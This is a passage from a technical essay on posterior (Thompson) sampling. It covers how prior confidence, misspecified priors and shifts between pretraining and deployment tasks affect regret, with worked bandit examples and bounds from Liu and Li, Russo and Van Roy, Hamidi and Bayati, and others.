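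An agent's average regret can be close to the best possible while its regret in a rare environment is large. In *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes*, Sellke and Valiant (2026) prove that posterior sampling picks a wrong arm at most twice as often, on average over the prior, as any other policy, provided that the arms are independent under the prior and an arm's state changes only when the agent plays it. The example satisfies both conditions and almost reaches the factor of two, since posterior sampling makes 0.0199 mistakes on average and the Bayes-optimal agent makes 0.01. But the Bayes-optimal agent gets every round wrong in the rare environment, so staying within a factor of two of its average doesn't prevent large regret there.

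Posterior sampling eventually recovers in the rare environment. It needs about 1/p tries to draw that environment, so its regret there levels off at about 1/(2p), or 500,000. It loses about 316,000 over a million rounds and just under 500,000 over ten million. This regret is sublinear, as Osband and colleagues' argument implies, but over the first 10,000 rounds it is still 99.5% of the maximum. The Bayes-optimal agent's behaviour changes abruptly when the run length reaches a million rounds. In runs at least that long, it tries B at once because the expected gain from B outweighs the loss from one try.

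### Why a more confident prior lowers the average

The bound 14√(KT) ignores what the prior contains. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, prove one that uses it. For posterior sampling with rewards that span a range of at most 1,

$$\text{Bayesian regret}\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,K\,H\,T},$$

where H is the entropy of the best arm under the prior, a measure of how uncertain the agent is about which arm is best. Their proof relates the agent's losses to what it learns. They show that the square of the expected regret in a round is at most K/2 times the information the agent expects to gain about the best arm in that round. An agent that expects to lose a lot must also expect to learn a lot. The total it can learn is at most H, since that is all the uncertainty it had, and summing over the rounds gives the bound. RAFA's regret bound contains an entropy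 term for the same reason.

If a prior puts all its probability on one environment, H = 0 and the bound is zero. The agent knows the best arm in that environment, so it has no regret there, and its regret in any other environment does not count towards the average. Liu and Li point out that Bayesian regret is in effect defined as if the prior were correct, so it cannot be used to tell a good prior from a bad one.

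The effect appears even when the prior is well short of certain. The next table gives Russo and Van Roy's bound on average regret over a million rounds, for a prior over two environments with different best arms. It also gives that bound divided by p, the prior probability of the rarer environment, which bounds the regret in that environment.

| Probability of the rarer environment | Bound on Bayesian regret | Resulting bound on regret in the rarer environment |
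|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 833 | 1,670 |
| 0.1 | 570 | 5,700 |
| 0.01 | 237 | 23,700 |
| 0.0001 | 32 | 320,000 |
| 0.000001 | 3.8 | None below the maximum of 1,000,000 |

As the prior puts more probability on the common environment, the guarantee on average regret improves but the one for the rarer environment gets worse. A developer who reports only average regret would see steady improvement down the table.

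A correct prior can lower average regret. In *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making*, Shufaro, Benor and Mannor (2026) consider the choice among eight doses of a chemotherapy drug. If all eight are equally likely to be best, the entropy of the best dose is 2.08 nats. They calculate that a pharmacological model fitted to earlier patients could remove at most 0.77 nats before treatment starts, leaving at least 1.31. Because Bayesian regret grows with the square root of the remaining entropy, the number of treatment cycles needed to reach a given average regret could fall by a factor of up to about 1.6, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

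The prior's confidence matters less in some smoother problems. *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) studies rewards that depend linearly on d unknown parameters with a Gaussian prior. It shows that the width of the prior adds to Bayesian regret only at the start. Once the agent has explored each of the d directions, the noise in the rewards determines how fast regret grows, whatever the prior was.

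If the true environment has probability zero and the prior contains nothing similar, Bayesian regret doesn't limit the regret in that environment, though the outcome may still be good. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) classifies the long-run behaviour of posterior sampling with two arms when the agent's model is wrong. In some cases the agent settles on the better arm and its long-run average regret is zero, but in others the evidence moves its beliefs towards a model in which the worse arm is the best choice, and the regret persists.

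### How regret depends on the prior probability of the truth

Liu and Li ask how high posterior sampling's regret can be in one fixed environment, as a function of the probability p that the prior gave it. For two arms and two possible environments they prove upper bounds of order

$$\sqrt{T/p}\quad\text{in general},\qquad \sqrt{(1-p)\,T}\quad\text{when }p\text{ is close to 1}.$$

The proof of these rates requires that no reward be more than s times as likely in one environment as in the other, for some constant s, so that no single observation can identify the environment with certainty. Lower bounds with the same dependence on T and p show that posterior sampling cannot achieve better rates.

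Both lower bounds come from essentially the same bandit. A safe arm wins half the time in either environment. A risky arm wins with probability 1/2 + Δ in the unlikely environment and 1/2 − Δ in the likely one. Only the risky arm helps tell the environments apart, and the agent picks it only when it draws the unlikely environment. So an agent that assigns low probability to the unlikely environment rarely collects evidence for it.

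Liu and Li choose Δ to make regret in the unlikely environment as large as possible. If that environment has probability 0.01 and the run lasts a million rounds, Δ is about 0.0035. When the unlikely environment is the true one, each try of the risky arm raises its log odds by about 0.0001 on average, so the agent needs about 46,000 tries to raise its probability from 1% to 50%. At its starting rate, the agent makes only 10,000 tries in the whole run. A larger Δ would reduce regret by letting the agent learn sooner, and a smaller Δ would reduce it because each mistake would add less regret.

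The agent can lose at most ΔT ≈ 3,536 in this bandit. Its expected regret in the unlikely environment is about 3,000, according to a continuous-time approximation. In the likely environment, its regret is only about 30, which comes from occasionally trying the risky arm. The ratio of the larger regret to the smaller is 99 to 1, the same as the ratio of the likely environment's prior probability to the unlikely one's. The Bayesian regret is about 60.

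### The martingale behind the proof

The upper bounds rely on the fact that 1/p_t is a martingale, where p_t is the posterior probability of the true environment at round t. This means the expected value of 1/p_t after the next observation equals its current value, whichever arm the agent picks.

Suppose the true environment has a posterior probability of 0.01, and the arm the agent picks wins 60% of the time in that environment and 40% of the time in the alternative. A win raises the probability to about 0.0149, whose inverse is 67. A loss lowers it to about 0.0067, whose inverse is 149.5. The average inverse in the true environment is 0.6 × 67 + 0.4 × 149.5 = 100, which is the inverse of 0.01.

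This limits how often unlucky observations can badly mislead the agent. For the posterior probability of the true environment to fall from 0.01 to 0.001, its inverse must rise from 100 to 1,000. Since the expected inverse stays at 100, the chance that this ever happens is at most one in ten. In general, the chance that the probability ever falls from p to a lower level b is at most b/p.

For small p, Liu and Li turn this into a regret bound as follows, where Δ is now the gap between the arms in the true environment:

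1. They follow the posterior probability of the truth until it either rises from p to 1.5p or falls to b.
2. Until then, the log of the posterior probability rises by at least bΔ²/16 per round on average. The wait therefore lasts on the order of 1/(bΔ²) rounds, and the agent loses on the order of 1/(bΔ).
3. If the probability falls to b, they assume that the agent picks the wrong arm for the rest of the run and loses ΔT. The chance of this is at most b/p, so it adds at most bΔT/p.
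4. Setting b = √(p/T)/Δ makes both losses of order √(T/p).
5. They repeat the argument from 1.5p, and so on until the probability reaches 1/3. Each stage costs less than the one before by a constant factor, so the total is still of order √(T/p). A separate argument covers the rest of the run, which adds a loss of order √T.

Liu and Li's upper bound is 1,490 s√(T/p), which exceeds T unless the run is longer than about two million divided by p. Dividing Russo and Van Roy's bound by p gives a slightly worse rate, with an extra factor of √log(1/p), but much lower values. For p = 0.01 and a million rounds, it gives 23,700, while Liu and Li's gives at least 14.9 million. Liu and Li's lower bound is also loose, at 42 for the bandit in which the agent loses about 3,000. Their theorems are therefore useful for understanding how regret scales with p, but much less useful for calculating a given agent's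 regret.

The lower bounds extend to any countable class of environments, because one can make all the environments other than the true one behave alike. Liu and Li conjecture that the matching upper bounds extend too, but prove them only for two environments. They conclude that posterior sampling may explore too little in general. An algorithm that ignores the prior can keep its regret at order √T in both environments, but it has higher regret than posterior sampling when the prior is right.

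### Why a predictor recovers faster than an agent

Evidence multiplies odds, so the number of observations needed to overturn a prior grows only with the logarithm of the prior odds. The dependence on 1/p is therefore not a general feature of Bayesian learning.

Shufaro and colleagues' lower bound on the regret from a confidently wrong prior has this logarithmic form. It applies to any algorithm that never picks an arm less often than one it considers less likely to be best, which includes posterior sampling. In their dosing example, the prior puts 80% on one wrong dose out of eight, and the gap in success rates is 0.2. The algorithm must incur a regret of at least 6, equivalent to about 30 cycles at a wrong dose, before it can identify the right dose with 99% confidence. If the prior put 99.9999% on the wrong dose, the bound would be about 13.6. Actual regret may be higher, because the bound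 reflects only how much evidence the agent needs, and in a bandit like Liu and Li's the agent may have to wait far longer for that evidence than the bound implies.

A predictor doesn't have to wait. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?*, study a language model that predicts the answers to a series of examples in its prompt. A hidden concept z* generates the answers, and the model has seen many concepts in pretraining, with probabilities P(z). They first suppose that pretraining was perfect, so that the model's predictions average over all concepts, weighted by the posterior. The probability it gives to the whole series of answers r₁, …, r_t is then a sum over concepts, and the sum is at least as large as the term for the true one:

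$$P(r_1,\dots,r_t)=\sum_z P(z)\,P(r_1,\dots,r_t\mid z)\ \ge\ P(z^*)\,P(r_1,\dots,r_t\mid z^*).$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that the model's average log loss exceeds that of a predictor who knew z* by at most

$$\frac{\log\big(1/P(z^*)\big)}{t}.$$

For a concept with a probability of one in a million, the total excess is at most 13.8 nats, however long the series. Over 10,000 examples, that is about 0.0014 nats per prediction. Like the 1/p inequality, this bound holds because a sum of nonnegative terms is at least as large as any one of them. Here the sum is a probability, and taking the logarithm turns the factor 1/p into a small additive term, ln(1/p).

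This result is weaker when pretraining is imperfect, because Zhang and colleagues then add the average pretraining error multiplied by a coverage factor. This factor, like RAFA's ζ, is the largest ratio of any prompt's probability in use to its probability in pretraining. If users set only the one-in-a-million task, and no other task produces similar prompts, the factor is about a million or more, so the result again depends on 1/p.

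Even a perfect predictor gets its low log loss from examples that don't depend on its beliefs. If it gives the true concept a low probability, the next example corrects it. But an agent's beliefs affect which evidence it sees. In the example with arms A and B, if posterior sampling could also see B's reward in every round, it would discover the rare environment after one round, and its regret there would fall from 4,975 to at most 0.5. Without that information, an agent that always chooses A predicts every reward it receives perfectly, because A gives 1/2 in both environments, yet its regret in the rare environment is 5,000.

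## When posterior sampling has a guarantee for every environment

Posterior sampling does badly in an environment with small prior probability p because it may take about 1/p rounds to try the arm that would correct the posterior. Some priors keep this delay short in every environment. If the prior is spread out and treats the arms as independent, posterior sampling has near-optimal regret in each environment, not just on average over the prior.

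### Independent arms and a uniform prior

Suppose each arm either wins or loses, and under the prior the arms' win rates are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Shipra Agrawal and Navin Goyal proved that posterior sampling's worst-case regret then matches the minimax rate up to logarithmic factors, as Hamidi and Bayati (2020) recount in *On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling*. In 2012 Emilie Kaufmann, Nathaniel Korda and Rémi Munos proved that posterior sampling's regret in each fixed environment grows like log T, with the smallest constant possible for an algorithm that does well in every environment.

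A proof of this kind counts how often the agent picks a worse arm. This can happen because the draw for the worse arm is too high, an error that corrects itself because each pick brings evidence about that arm. It can also happen because the draw for the best arm is too low. The agent then learns nothing about the best arm, so that arm's posterior stays the same until a draw is high enough. If a draw is high enough with probability q, the expected wait is 1/q rounds. The proof needs the spread-out prior to limit these waits.

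For example, let the best arm win 60% of the time, and let the agent already know that the other arm wins 50% of the time. Suppose the best arm loses its first k tries. Under the uniform prior, the next draw of its win rate exceeds 0.5 with probability 0.5^(k+1), so the expected wait is 2^(k+1) rounds. But the chance of k losses in a row is only 0.4^k, and the product is

$$0.4^k\times 2^{k+1}=2\times 0.8^k.$$

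As k increases, the probability of bad luck falls faster than the wait grows, and the products of the two sum to 10 rounds over all k. Other unlucky histories behave similarly, so the total wait doesn't grow with the horizon.

If the uniform prior is replaced with one equivalent to having already seen the best arm lose 20 times, every wait is 2²⁰ times as long, and the total is about 10 million rounds instead of 10. Regret in this environment still levels off eventually, but not within any ordinary run. The proof therefore works only if the prior gives the best arm a reasonable chance of a high draw, whichever arm is best. The priors in Liu and Li's lower bounds don't meet this requirement when they give the true environment a small probability.

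### Decision processes

*Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning* (Agrawal and Jia, 2017) modifies posterior sampling to get a worst-case bound for Markov decision processes. The bound covers "communicating" processes, in which the agent can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average. This excludes environments where a mistake can leave the agent in a state from which it cannot return. The agent knows the rewards but not D or the transition probabilities, so it has to learn where each action leads.

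Agrawal and Jia's algorithm differs from plain posterior sampling in several ways:

1. It draws many sets of transition probabilities for each state and action, roughly as many as there are states.
2. It first widens the posterior by dividing its counts of past transitions by a factor of order log T, as if it had seen that much less data.
3. It plans as if it could choose, for each state and action, whichever draw is most favourable.
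4. For actions it has rarely tried in a state, it replaces the posterior with a simpler optimistic rule.

The agent keeps the resulting policy until the number of times it has tried some action in some state has doubled. A single draw may make the environment look worse than it is. But if the agent takes many draws from a wide distribution and can choose freely among them, the estimated value of the planned policy will very probably be at least as high as the true value of the best policy, which gives the agent a reason to try the planned policy.

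The 2017 paper gave a regret bound of order D√(SAT) for S states and A actions, when T is at least S⁵A. The proof relied on a lemma that the total error in estimated transition probabilities does not depend on the number of states. *Concentration Inequalities for Multinoulli Random Variables* (Qian, Fruit and colleagues, 2020) showed that this error grows like √S. With S equally likely next states and n observations, each estimate is off by about 1/√(nS), and S such errors add up to about √(S/n). *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function* (2019) contains another counterexample to the lemma.

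The journal version, Agrawal and Jia's *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), has a weaker bound of order DS√(AT), which is ten times as large when there are 100 states. The bound holds with high probability in every communicating process, whereas Osband and colleagues' bound for plain posterior sampling applies to regret averaged over a prior. Agrawal and Jia do not know whether the extra draws are necessary for the algorithm or only for their proof. For processes that restart after a fixed number of steps, *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Few Samples and Tight Guarantees* (2022) reduces the number of draws to logarithmic order.

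### A linear bandit where the guarantee fails

In a linear bandit, each action is described by a list of d features, and its average reward is the sum of those features weighted by d unknown parameters, so evidence about one action affects the agent's estimates for other actions with similar features. Linear Thompson sampling typically starts with independent normal priors on the parameters, with mean 0 and variance 1, and assumes normal noise with variance 1. If both assumptions are correct, its Bayesian regret is of order d√T up to logarithmic factors, which is close to the best possible.

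Hamidi and Bayati proved that no such bound holds in every environment. They constructed problems in which regret grows in proportion to T until T is exponentially large in d.

One construction has 3d parameters and three fixed actions. The first action, "pass", has zero for every feature, so its average reward is 0 whatever the parameters are. The second, a decoy, has −1/√d for each of the first d features and zero for the rest. The third has the same first d features as the decoy and +1/√d for each of the other 2d.

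Let d be 400 and let every parameter equal 1. The decoy's average reward is then −20 and the third action's is +20. Posterior sampling fails as follows:

1. In the first round, the agent picks the decoy with probability 1/4 and receives about −20.
2. It attributes half of this surprise to noise, so its estimate for the decoy falls from 0 to about −10.
3. The third action shares the features that now look bad, so its estimate also falls to about −10, with a standard deviation of about 1.6.
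4. To prefer the third action to passing, the agent needs a draw more than six standard deviations above the mean. The chance is about one in 8 billion per round.
5. The agent passes instead. Passing gives it no information, so its chance of picking the third action doesn't change, and it loses 20 in every round.

This is consistent with the Bayesian bound. Under the agent's prior, the decoy's average reward has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a value of −20 is 20 standard deviations below the mean, and such environments contribute almost nothing to the average regret. When Hamidi and Bayati instead draw the parameters from a distribution with a positive mean, the average regret is also linear.

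### Which of the constructions have a correct prior

A correct prior and noise model don't protect the agent if an adversary who knows the parameters chooses the available actions. In Hamidi and Bayati's informal version, the agent first observes each of d parameters once, with noise. The adversary then offers only "pass" and one action whose features line up with the errors in the agent's estimates. Those errors add up to an underestimate of order √d, while the random deviations in a posterior draw mostly cancel. With 100 parameters, the action is typically worth about 5, but the agent estimates its value at about −5 and has about a four in a million chance of picking it. The Bayesian bound does not apply because it assumes that the available actions reveal nothing about the parameters beyond what the agent has already observed.

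Another construction fixes the sets of actions in advance, without knowledge of the parameters. The agent assumes that the prior variance and the noise variance are both 1, and it fails if their true values differ from each other. This can happen even when the prior is correct, for instance if the rewards contain no noise. The agent observes each parameter in a pair once, then chooses one to observe again, and it tends to choose the higher one. Because it wrongly discounted the first observation as partly noise, the second raises its estimate further. Over many pairs, its estimate of the sum of all parameters drifts upwards, so it undervalues an action whose reward falls as that sum rises.

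More accurate data thus makes the agent fail, but only in very large problems. According to Hamidi and Bayati's formula, the drift without noise is about 0.054 per pair, so a problem needs thousands of pairs before the agent's chance of picking the undervalued action is typically as low as one in a million.

| Construction | Prior | Noise model | Who sets the actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Correct | Correct | Someone who knows the parameters |
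| Changing actions | Correct only if the noise model is wrong | Correct only if the prior is wrong | Fixed in advance |
| Decoy | Wrong mean | Can be correct | Fixed in advance |

The Bayesian bound rules out linear regret when the prior and noise model are correct and the actions are set without knowledge of the parameters, so no construction with linear regret meets all three conditions. A guarantee for every environment would also have to cover the decoy problem, where the agent can fail even with a correct noise model.

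### Widening and tempering the posterior

The usual fix is to sample from a wider distribution than the posterior. Hamidi and Bayati show that regret is sublinear if draws are optimistic often enough. A draw is optimistic if the best action in the drawn environment has at least as high an expected reward as the best action in the true environment. Multiplying the posterior's standard deviation by about √d makes draws optimistic often enough. In the adversary's example, this raises the chance of picking the good action from four in a million to about one in three.

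Wider draws also make bad actions look good more often. The regret bound rises from order d√T to order d√d√T, so with 100 parameters it is ten times as high. Hamidi and Bayati show by construction that inflating the posterior this much is unavoidable in general. They also prove that much less inflation is enough when the best action varies in direction from round to round and the posterior is about equally wide in all directions. In a simulation with 50 parameters and 100 random actions per round, a version that inflated the posterior less when it was even had regret much closer to the uninflated algorithm's than to the fully inflated one's.

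Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling*, derive the inflation from a change to Bayes' rule. They raise the likelihood of the data to a power α between 0 and 1:

$$P_\alpha(\theta\mid \text{data})\ \propto\ P(\theta)\,P(\text{data}\mid\theta)^{\alpha}.$$

With α = 1/d, each observation counts as 1/d of an observation, which multiplies the posterior variance by about d once the data outweigh the prior. They prove a regret bound of order d√d√T, up to a logarithm, for a broad class of priors and reward distributions. They also prove a lower bound of the same order for this α, so the extra √d comes from tempering and not from a weakness in the proof.

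Tempering reduces the weight of the evidence but leaves the prior unchanged. In the decoy example, with α = 1/1,200, the reward of −20 would lower the estimate for the third action by only about 0.02, and the agent would soon try that action. Tempering would not help in the earlier example where arm B is better with probability one in a million. The agent has no evidence about B to discount, so it would still try B about once in a million rounds. Jaiswal and colleagues' theorem excludes this case by requiring that the prior put enough probability near the true parameters and that the agent have actions that distinguish between similar environments.

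### Favouring optimistic environments

Tong Zhang's "feel-good" Thompson sampling changes the posterior to give extra weight to environments where the best achievable reward is high. As Jaiswal and colleagues describe it, the algorithm also scores each environment by how well it predicts past rewards, using squared errors. Its regret bound matches the lower bound for linear bandits.

In the one-in-a-million example, arm A gives a reward of 1/2, and arm B gives 0 in the common environment and 1 in the rare one, which has prior probability p. Suppose that after each round the agent multiplies every environment's weight by e^(λb), where b is the best reward available in that environment, and by e^(−s), where s is the squared error of its prediction. While the agent plays A, s is 0 for both environments, but the odds of the rare one rise by a factor of e^(λ/2) per round. The odds become even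 after (2/λ) log(1/p) rounds, whereas ordinary posterior sampling takes about 1/p rounds to first play B.

A larger λ shortens this wait, but it also makes the agent return to B more often in the common environment. Over 10,000 rounds, λ = 0.074 balances the two effects, and regret is below 190 in either environment. Ordinary posterior sampling has regret of 4,975 in the rare environment and 0.005 in the common one. With the best choice of λ, regret in this example is about ½√(T log(1/p)). If p, the rare environment's probability, fell from one in a million to one in a trillion, regret would rise by only about 40%.

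Xu and Zeevi (2023), in *Bayesian Design Principles for Frequentist Sequential Learning*, remove the dependence on a prior altogether. Their algorithm starts with equal probabilities for all arms and repeats these steps:

1. It constructs a belief about the environment under which its current arm probabilities would perform badly. The choice of belief includes a penalty for how much the agent would learn, and another for departing from the current probabilities.
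2. It picks an arm according to the current probabilities and observes the reward.
3. It updates the constructed belief by Bayes' rule. The posterior probability that each arm is best becomes that arm's probability in the next round.

The agent discards its belief after each round and constructs a new one. For K arms, Xu and Zeevi prove a regret bound of order √(KT log K) in every environment, including those where an adversary changes the rewards between rounds. With two arms and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 144. In exchange for this guarantee, the agent gives up the benefit of a good prior.

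### Averages over environments and over runs

When rewards change over time, average regret can be low even though failures are common. Bubeck and Sellke (2019), in *First-Order Bayesian Regret Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, give an example with two arms and a correct prior (Theorem 15). For the first third of the run, arm 1 has a loss of 1 in every round and arm 2 has no loss. After that, arm 1 has no loss, and a fair coin decides whether arm 2 has a loss of 1 in every remaining round or none.

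Before the coin toss, each arm has a 50% chance of having the lower total loss over the whole run, so posterior sampling picks each arm half the time. In a run of 30,000 rounds, it loses about 5,000 in the first 10,000 rounds. If the losses then stop, always playing arm 2 would have lost nothing, so the regret is about 5,000. If arm 2 starts losing instead, the agent soon switches to arm 1 for good. Arm 1 is then the better fixed arm, and always playing it would have lost 10,000, so the regret is about −5,000. The average regret is close to zero, although in half the environments regret grows linearly with the length of the run.

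The rule that regret in an environment is at most the Bayesian regret divided by p fails here because it requires regret to be nonnegative. In this example, regret can be negative because the agent can beat the benchmark, which has to play the same arm throughout. Bubeck and Sellke point out that other algorithms have low regret with high probability even without a prior.

A guarantee for a fixed environment still averages over runs. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) studies algorithms, including Thompson sampling, whose expected regret grows as slowly as possible in every environment of a class. With normally distributed rewards, the chance that such an algorithm's regret exceeds x is roughly 1/x, for x up to a fraction of the horizon. This rule gives only the rate of decline and leaves out factors that change more slowly. If two arms' mean rewards differ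 by 1 and the noise has variance 1, regret over a million rounds is typically about 28, but it exceeds 100,000 in very roughly one run in 100,000.

The cause is early bad luck with the best arm. An efficient algorithm soon stops trying an arm that looks bad, so about log T poor rewards are enough to make it neglect the best arm for most of the run. The probability of that many poor rewards is a power of 1/T. Overestimating a worse arm for that long would take a number of lucky rewards proportional to T, which is exponentially unlikely.

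The tail is thinner for win-or-lose rewards. If the arms win 60% and 50% of the time, the exponent is log 0.4/log 0.5, or about 1.32. The chance of neglecting the better arm for most of a million rounds is then on the order of 10⁻⁸ instead of 10⁻⁶. Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, prove matching upper and lower bounds on these tails for an optimistic algorithm when rewards take finitely many values.

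More exploration makes large regret less likely. Fan and Glynn show that making an optimistic algorithm explore twice as much can reduce the probability of regret above x from about 1/x to about 1/x², but it also increases expected regret.

### What a pretrained model lacks

A developer can give a small model a suitable prior by choosing its training tasks. Lee and colleagues' equivalence theorem implies that a perfect Decision-Pretrained Transformer trained on win-or-lose bandits with independent, uniform win rates would satisfy Agrawal and Goyal's worst-case regret bound.

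A general-purpose language model gets its prior from its training text, and pretraining doesn't guarantee every environment a minimum probability. The prior is also unlikely to treat actions as independent. One bad result from a software tool could lower the model's estimates for similar tools, and the agent might then never try them. The decoy lowered the estimate for the third action in the same way.

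Widening, tempering and feel-good weights all require access to the posterior over environments, which a language model does not expose. The closest available control is the sampling temperature, and raising it flattens the probabilities of the model's outputs. If a model's choice between arms A and B matched posterior sampling in the one-in-a-million example, a temperature of 2 would raise the chance of picking B to about one in a thousand. But none of these theorems cover temperature, and because it applies to each token, raising it also makes malformed commands more likely in longer outputs. It has no direct effect on the choice between plans in RAFA, because RAFA takes the plan with the highest score.

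Xu and Zeevi's algorithm could run outside the model and choose among a few fixed options, such as different prompts or tools. Its bound would hold whatever the model's prior was. But the bound would only cover regret relative to always using the best single option, and would not count the harm from an early choice that made all later rewards worse.

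## When deployment tasks differ from the pretraining tasks or are chosen by an adversary

A regret guarantee averaged over the pretraining prior applies to an agent that meets tasks in the same proportions as in pretraining. Deployed agents rarely do, because users bring some kinds of task far more often than they appeared in the training data, and others that never appeared in it. How much of the guarantee still holds depends on the distance between the pretraining and deployment distributions, which theorists measure in several ways.

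### The density ratio

Lee and colleagues allow for such a shift in their regret bound for the Decision-Pretrained Transformer. Their Corollary 6.2 assumes that no task is more than C times as likely in deployment as in pretraining. The average regret in deployment is then at most C times the bound for the pretraining distribution:

$$\frac{P_{\text{deploy}}(\theta)}{P_{\text{pre}}(\theta)}\le C\ \text{ for every }\theta\quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}_{\text{deploy}}[R(\pi,\theta)]\le C\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{pre}}[R(\pi,\theta)].$$

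Replacing each task's pretraining probability with its deployment probability multiplies each term of the average regret by at most C. Because regret is never negative, the average also grows by at most a factor of C.

If deployment uses only half of the pretraining tasks, in their old proportions, C is 2. If deployment consists of one task with pretraining probability p, C is 1/p, and the corollary reduces to the familiar bound of Bayesian regret divided by p. If deployment includes a task that pretraining never produced, C is infinite, however rare that task is. A single new task in a million therefore means that the corollary gives no finite bound, even on regret over the other 999,999.

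Average regret can still be bounded when a fraction ε of deployment tasks exceeds the ratio C. Assigning each of those tasks the maximum regret, which is T when rewards lie between 0 and 1, gives an average regret in deployment of at most C times the Bayesian regret, plus εT. For example, an agent with a Bayesian regret of 20 over 10,000 rounds, with C = 2 and ε = 0.001, would have an average regret of at most 50. Its regret could still be 10,000 on every task that exceeds the ratio.

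The ratio also covers only one of the mismatches that Lee and colleagues list. It doesn't account for a deployed agent visiting different states from those in its training data, or for its prompts containing histories that its own actions produced. Their theorem handles both by assuming that the network's predictions are exact for every possible history.

### Total variation

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of tasks. It lies between 0 and 1, so it stays finite even when deployment includes new tasks. For a given agent, moving from the pretraining distribution to the deployment distribution raises average regret by at most TV × T.

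Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, ask a different question: how much reward does posterior sampling lose by starting from the wrong prior instead of the right one? For a horizon of H rounds, and arms whose average rewards differ by at most B, they prove that the loss is at most

$$2H^2\cdot B\cdot \text{TV}.$$

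The argument follows two copies of the agent, one with each prior, in environments drawn from the true prior:

1. After some histories the two posteriors may be far apart. Averaged over the histories that the correct agent produces, however, their total variation distance is at most 2·TV.
2. A posterior sampler's action probabilities differ by no more than its posteriors do. If one pairs the two agents' random choices as closely as possible, they pick different arms in a given round with probability at most 2·TV.
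3. Over H rounds, the probability that their runs ever part is at most 2H·TV.
4. Runs that part differ in total reward by at most BH.

The rewards of any two agents differ by at most BH, so the bound is uninformative once TV exceeds 1/(2H). At H = 100 this threshold is 0.005, so the bound is uninformative if more than half a percent of the prior's probability is misplaced. At H = 10,000 the threshold is 0.00005.

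In the worst case, the loss does scale with H². Simchowitz and colleagues construct pairs of priors for which it is close to H²·TV/2, as if each round carried a probability TV of a mistake that ruined all the remaining rounds. But their construction needs many more arms than rounds. With few arms, the simpler argument about a given agent gives a tighter bound. For two arms and 10,000 rounds, Russo and Van Roy's theorem limits posterior sampling's regret under its own prior to 83. If TV is 0.01, moving that agent to deployment adds at most 100, for a total of at most 183, whereas the formula 2H²·TV gives two million.

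Simchowitz and colleagues had short tasks in mind, such as a news site that can make only a few recommendations before a visitor leaves. The site has no time to recover from a wrong prior, but it can estimate the right one from earlier visitors. For two common families of priors, they prove that on the order of 1/ε² episodes are enough to bring TV below ε. The tolerable ε shrinks like 1/H², so these bounds guarantee a fixed limit on the total loss only if the number of episodes grows like H⁴.

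One experiment used six arms and ten rounds per episode, with strong correlations between some of the arms' average rewards. After 5,000 episodes of learning both the averages and the correlations, a posterior sampler performed close to one given the true prior. The performance of a version that learned only the averages levelled off well below that.

### Divergence and prediction loss

A third measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL. It averages the logarithm of the density ratio over deployment tasks:

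$$\text{KL}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{deploy}}\left[\log\frac{P_{\text{deploy}}(\theta)}{P_{\text{pre}}(\theta)}\right].$$

KL is log(1/p) if deployment is a single task with pretraining probability p, and infinite if deployment includes any new task. By Pinsker's inequality, TV is at most √(KL/2), so a small KL divergence also limits the rise in regret.

The next table applies all three measures to an agent with a Bayesian regret of 20 over 10,000 rounds. "None" means no bound below the maximum of 10,000.

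| Deployment tasks | Bound from density ratio | Bound from TV | Bound from KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the pretraining tasks, in their old proportions | 40 | 5,020 | 5,907 |
| The pretraining tasks, with 1% replaced by new ones | None | 120 | None |
| One task with pretraining probability 0.01 | 2,000 | 9,920 | None |

The density ratio works well when the emphasis among tasks changes, and total variation works well when a small share of the tasks are new. The divergence gives the weakest result in every row, but its advantage is that a developer can measure it.

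Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024), in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, show how. They train a model on records of past bandit tasks to predict each arm's rewards, one after another. To choose an action, their agent has the model fill in every reward it has not yet seen, for every arm. It picks the arm with the highest average in the completed table, discards the invented rewards, and repeats this in the next round. If the model's predictions are correct, the procedure is exactly posterior sampling. If they are only approximate, and there are K arms, average regret satisfies

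$$\text{regret per round}\le\sqrt{\frac{K\log K}{2T}}+\sqrt{\frac{K}{2}\big(\ell(\hat p)-\ell(p^*)\big)}.$$

Here ℓ(p̂) is the model's expected log loss over one arm's whole sequence of T rewards, and ℓ(p*) is the loss of a perfect predictor. Their difference is a divergence. In a bandit where the agent's prior is wrong, this difference is at most the KL divergence between the true prior and the agent's prior for one arm. The theorem assumes that the arms are independent and that the order of an arm's rewards carries no information.

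Unlike RAFA's bound, this one has no coverage factor such as ζ, even though the agent's choices determine what it sees. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to bandits in which the agent receives new information before each choice, such as details about the current user. In both papers, regret and prediction loss are averages over tasks from the true distribution p*. A low loss on pretraining tasks therefore does not guarantee low regret when deployment tasks come from a different distribution.

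### A small divergence that costs a constant amount per round

The penalty for imperfect prediction in this bound doesn't shrink as the run gets longer. Example 3 in Cai and colleagues' paper shows that the actual penalty can persist too. A safe arm is known to win half the time. A risky arm's win rate is equally likely to be 3/4 or 1/4, but the agent's prior gives 3/4 a probability of only 1/T².

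Take one arm of each kind and T = 10,000, so that the agent's probability for a good risky arm is 10⁻⁸:

- Posterior sampling tries the risky arm only when it draws the value 3/4, which happens with probability 10⁻⁸ per round. The chance that it tries the arm even once during the run is about one in 10,000.
- If the risky arm is good, the agent loses 1/4 in nearly every round, or about 2,500 in total. This is the case half the time, so its average regret is about 1,250, or 1/8 per round.
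- The divergence between the true prior and the agent's is log(T/2), or about 8.5 nats.

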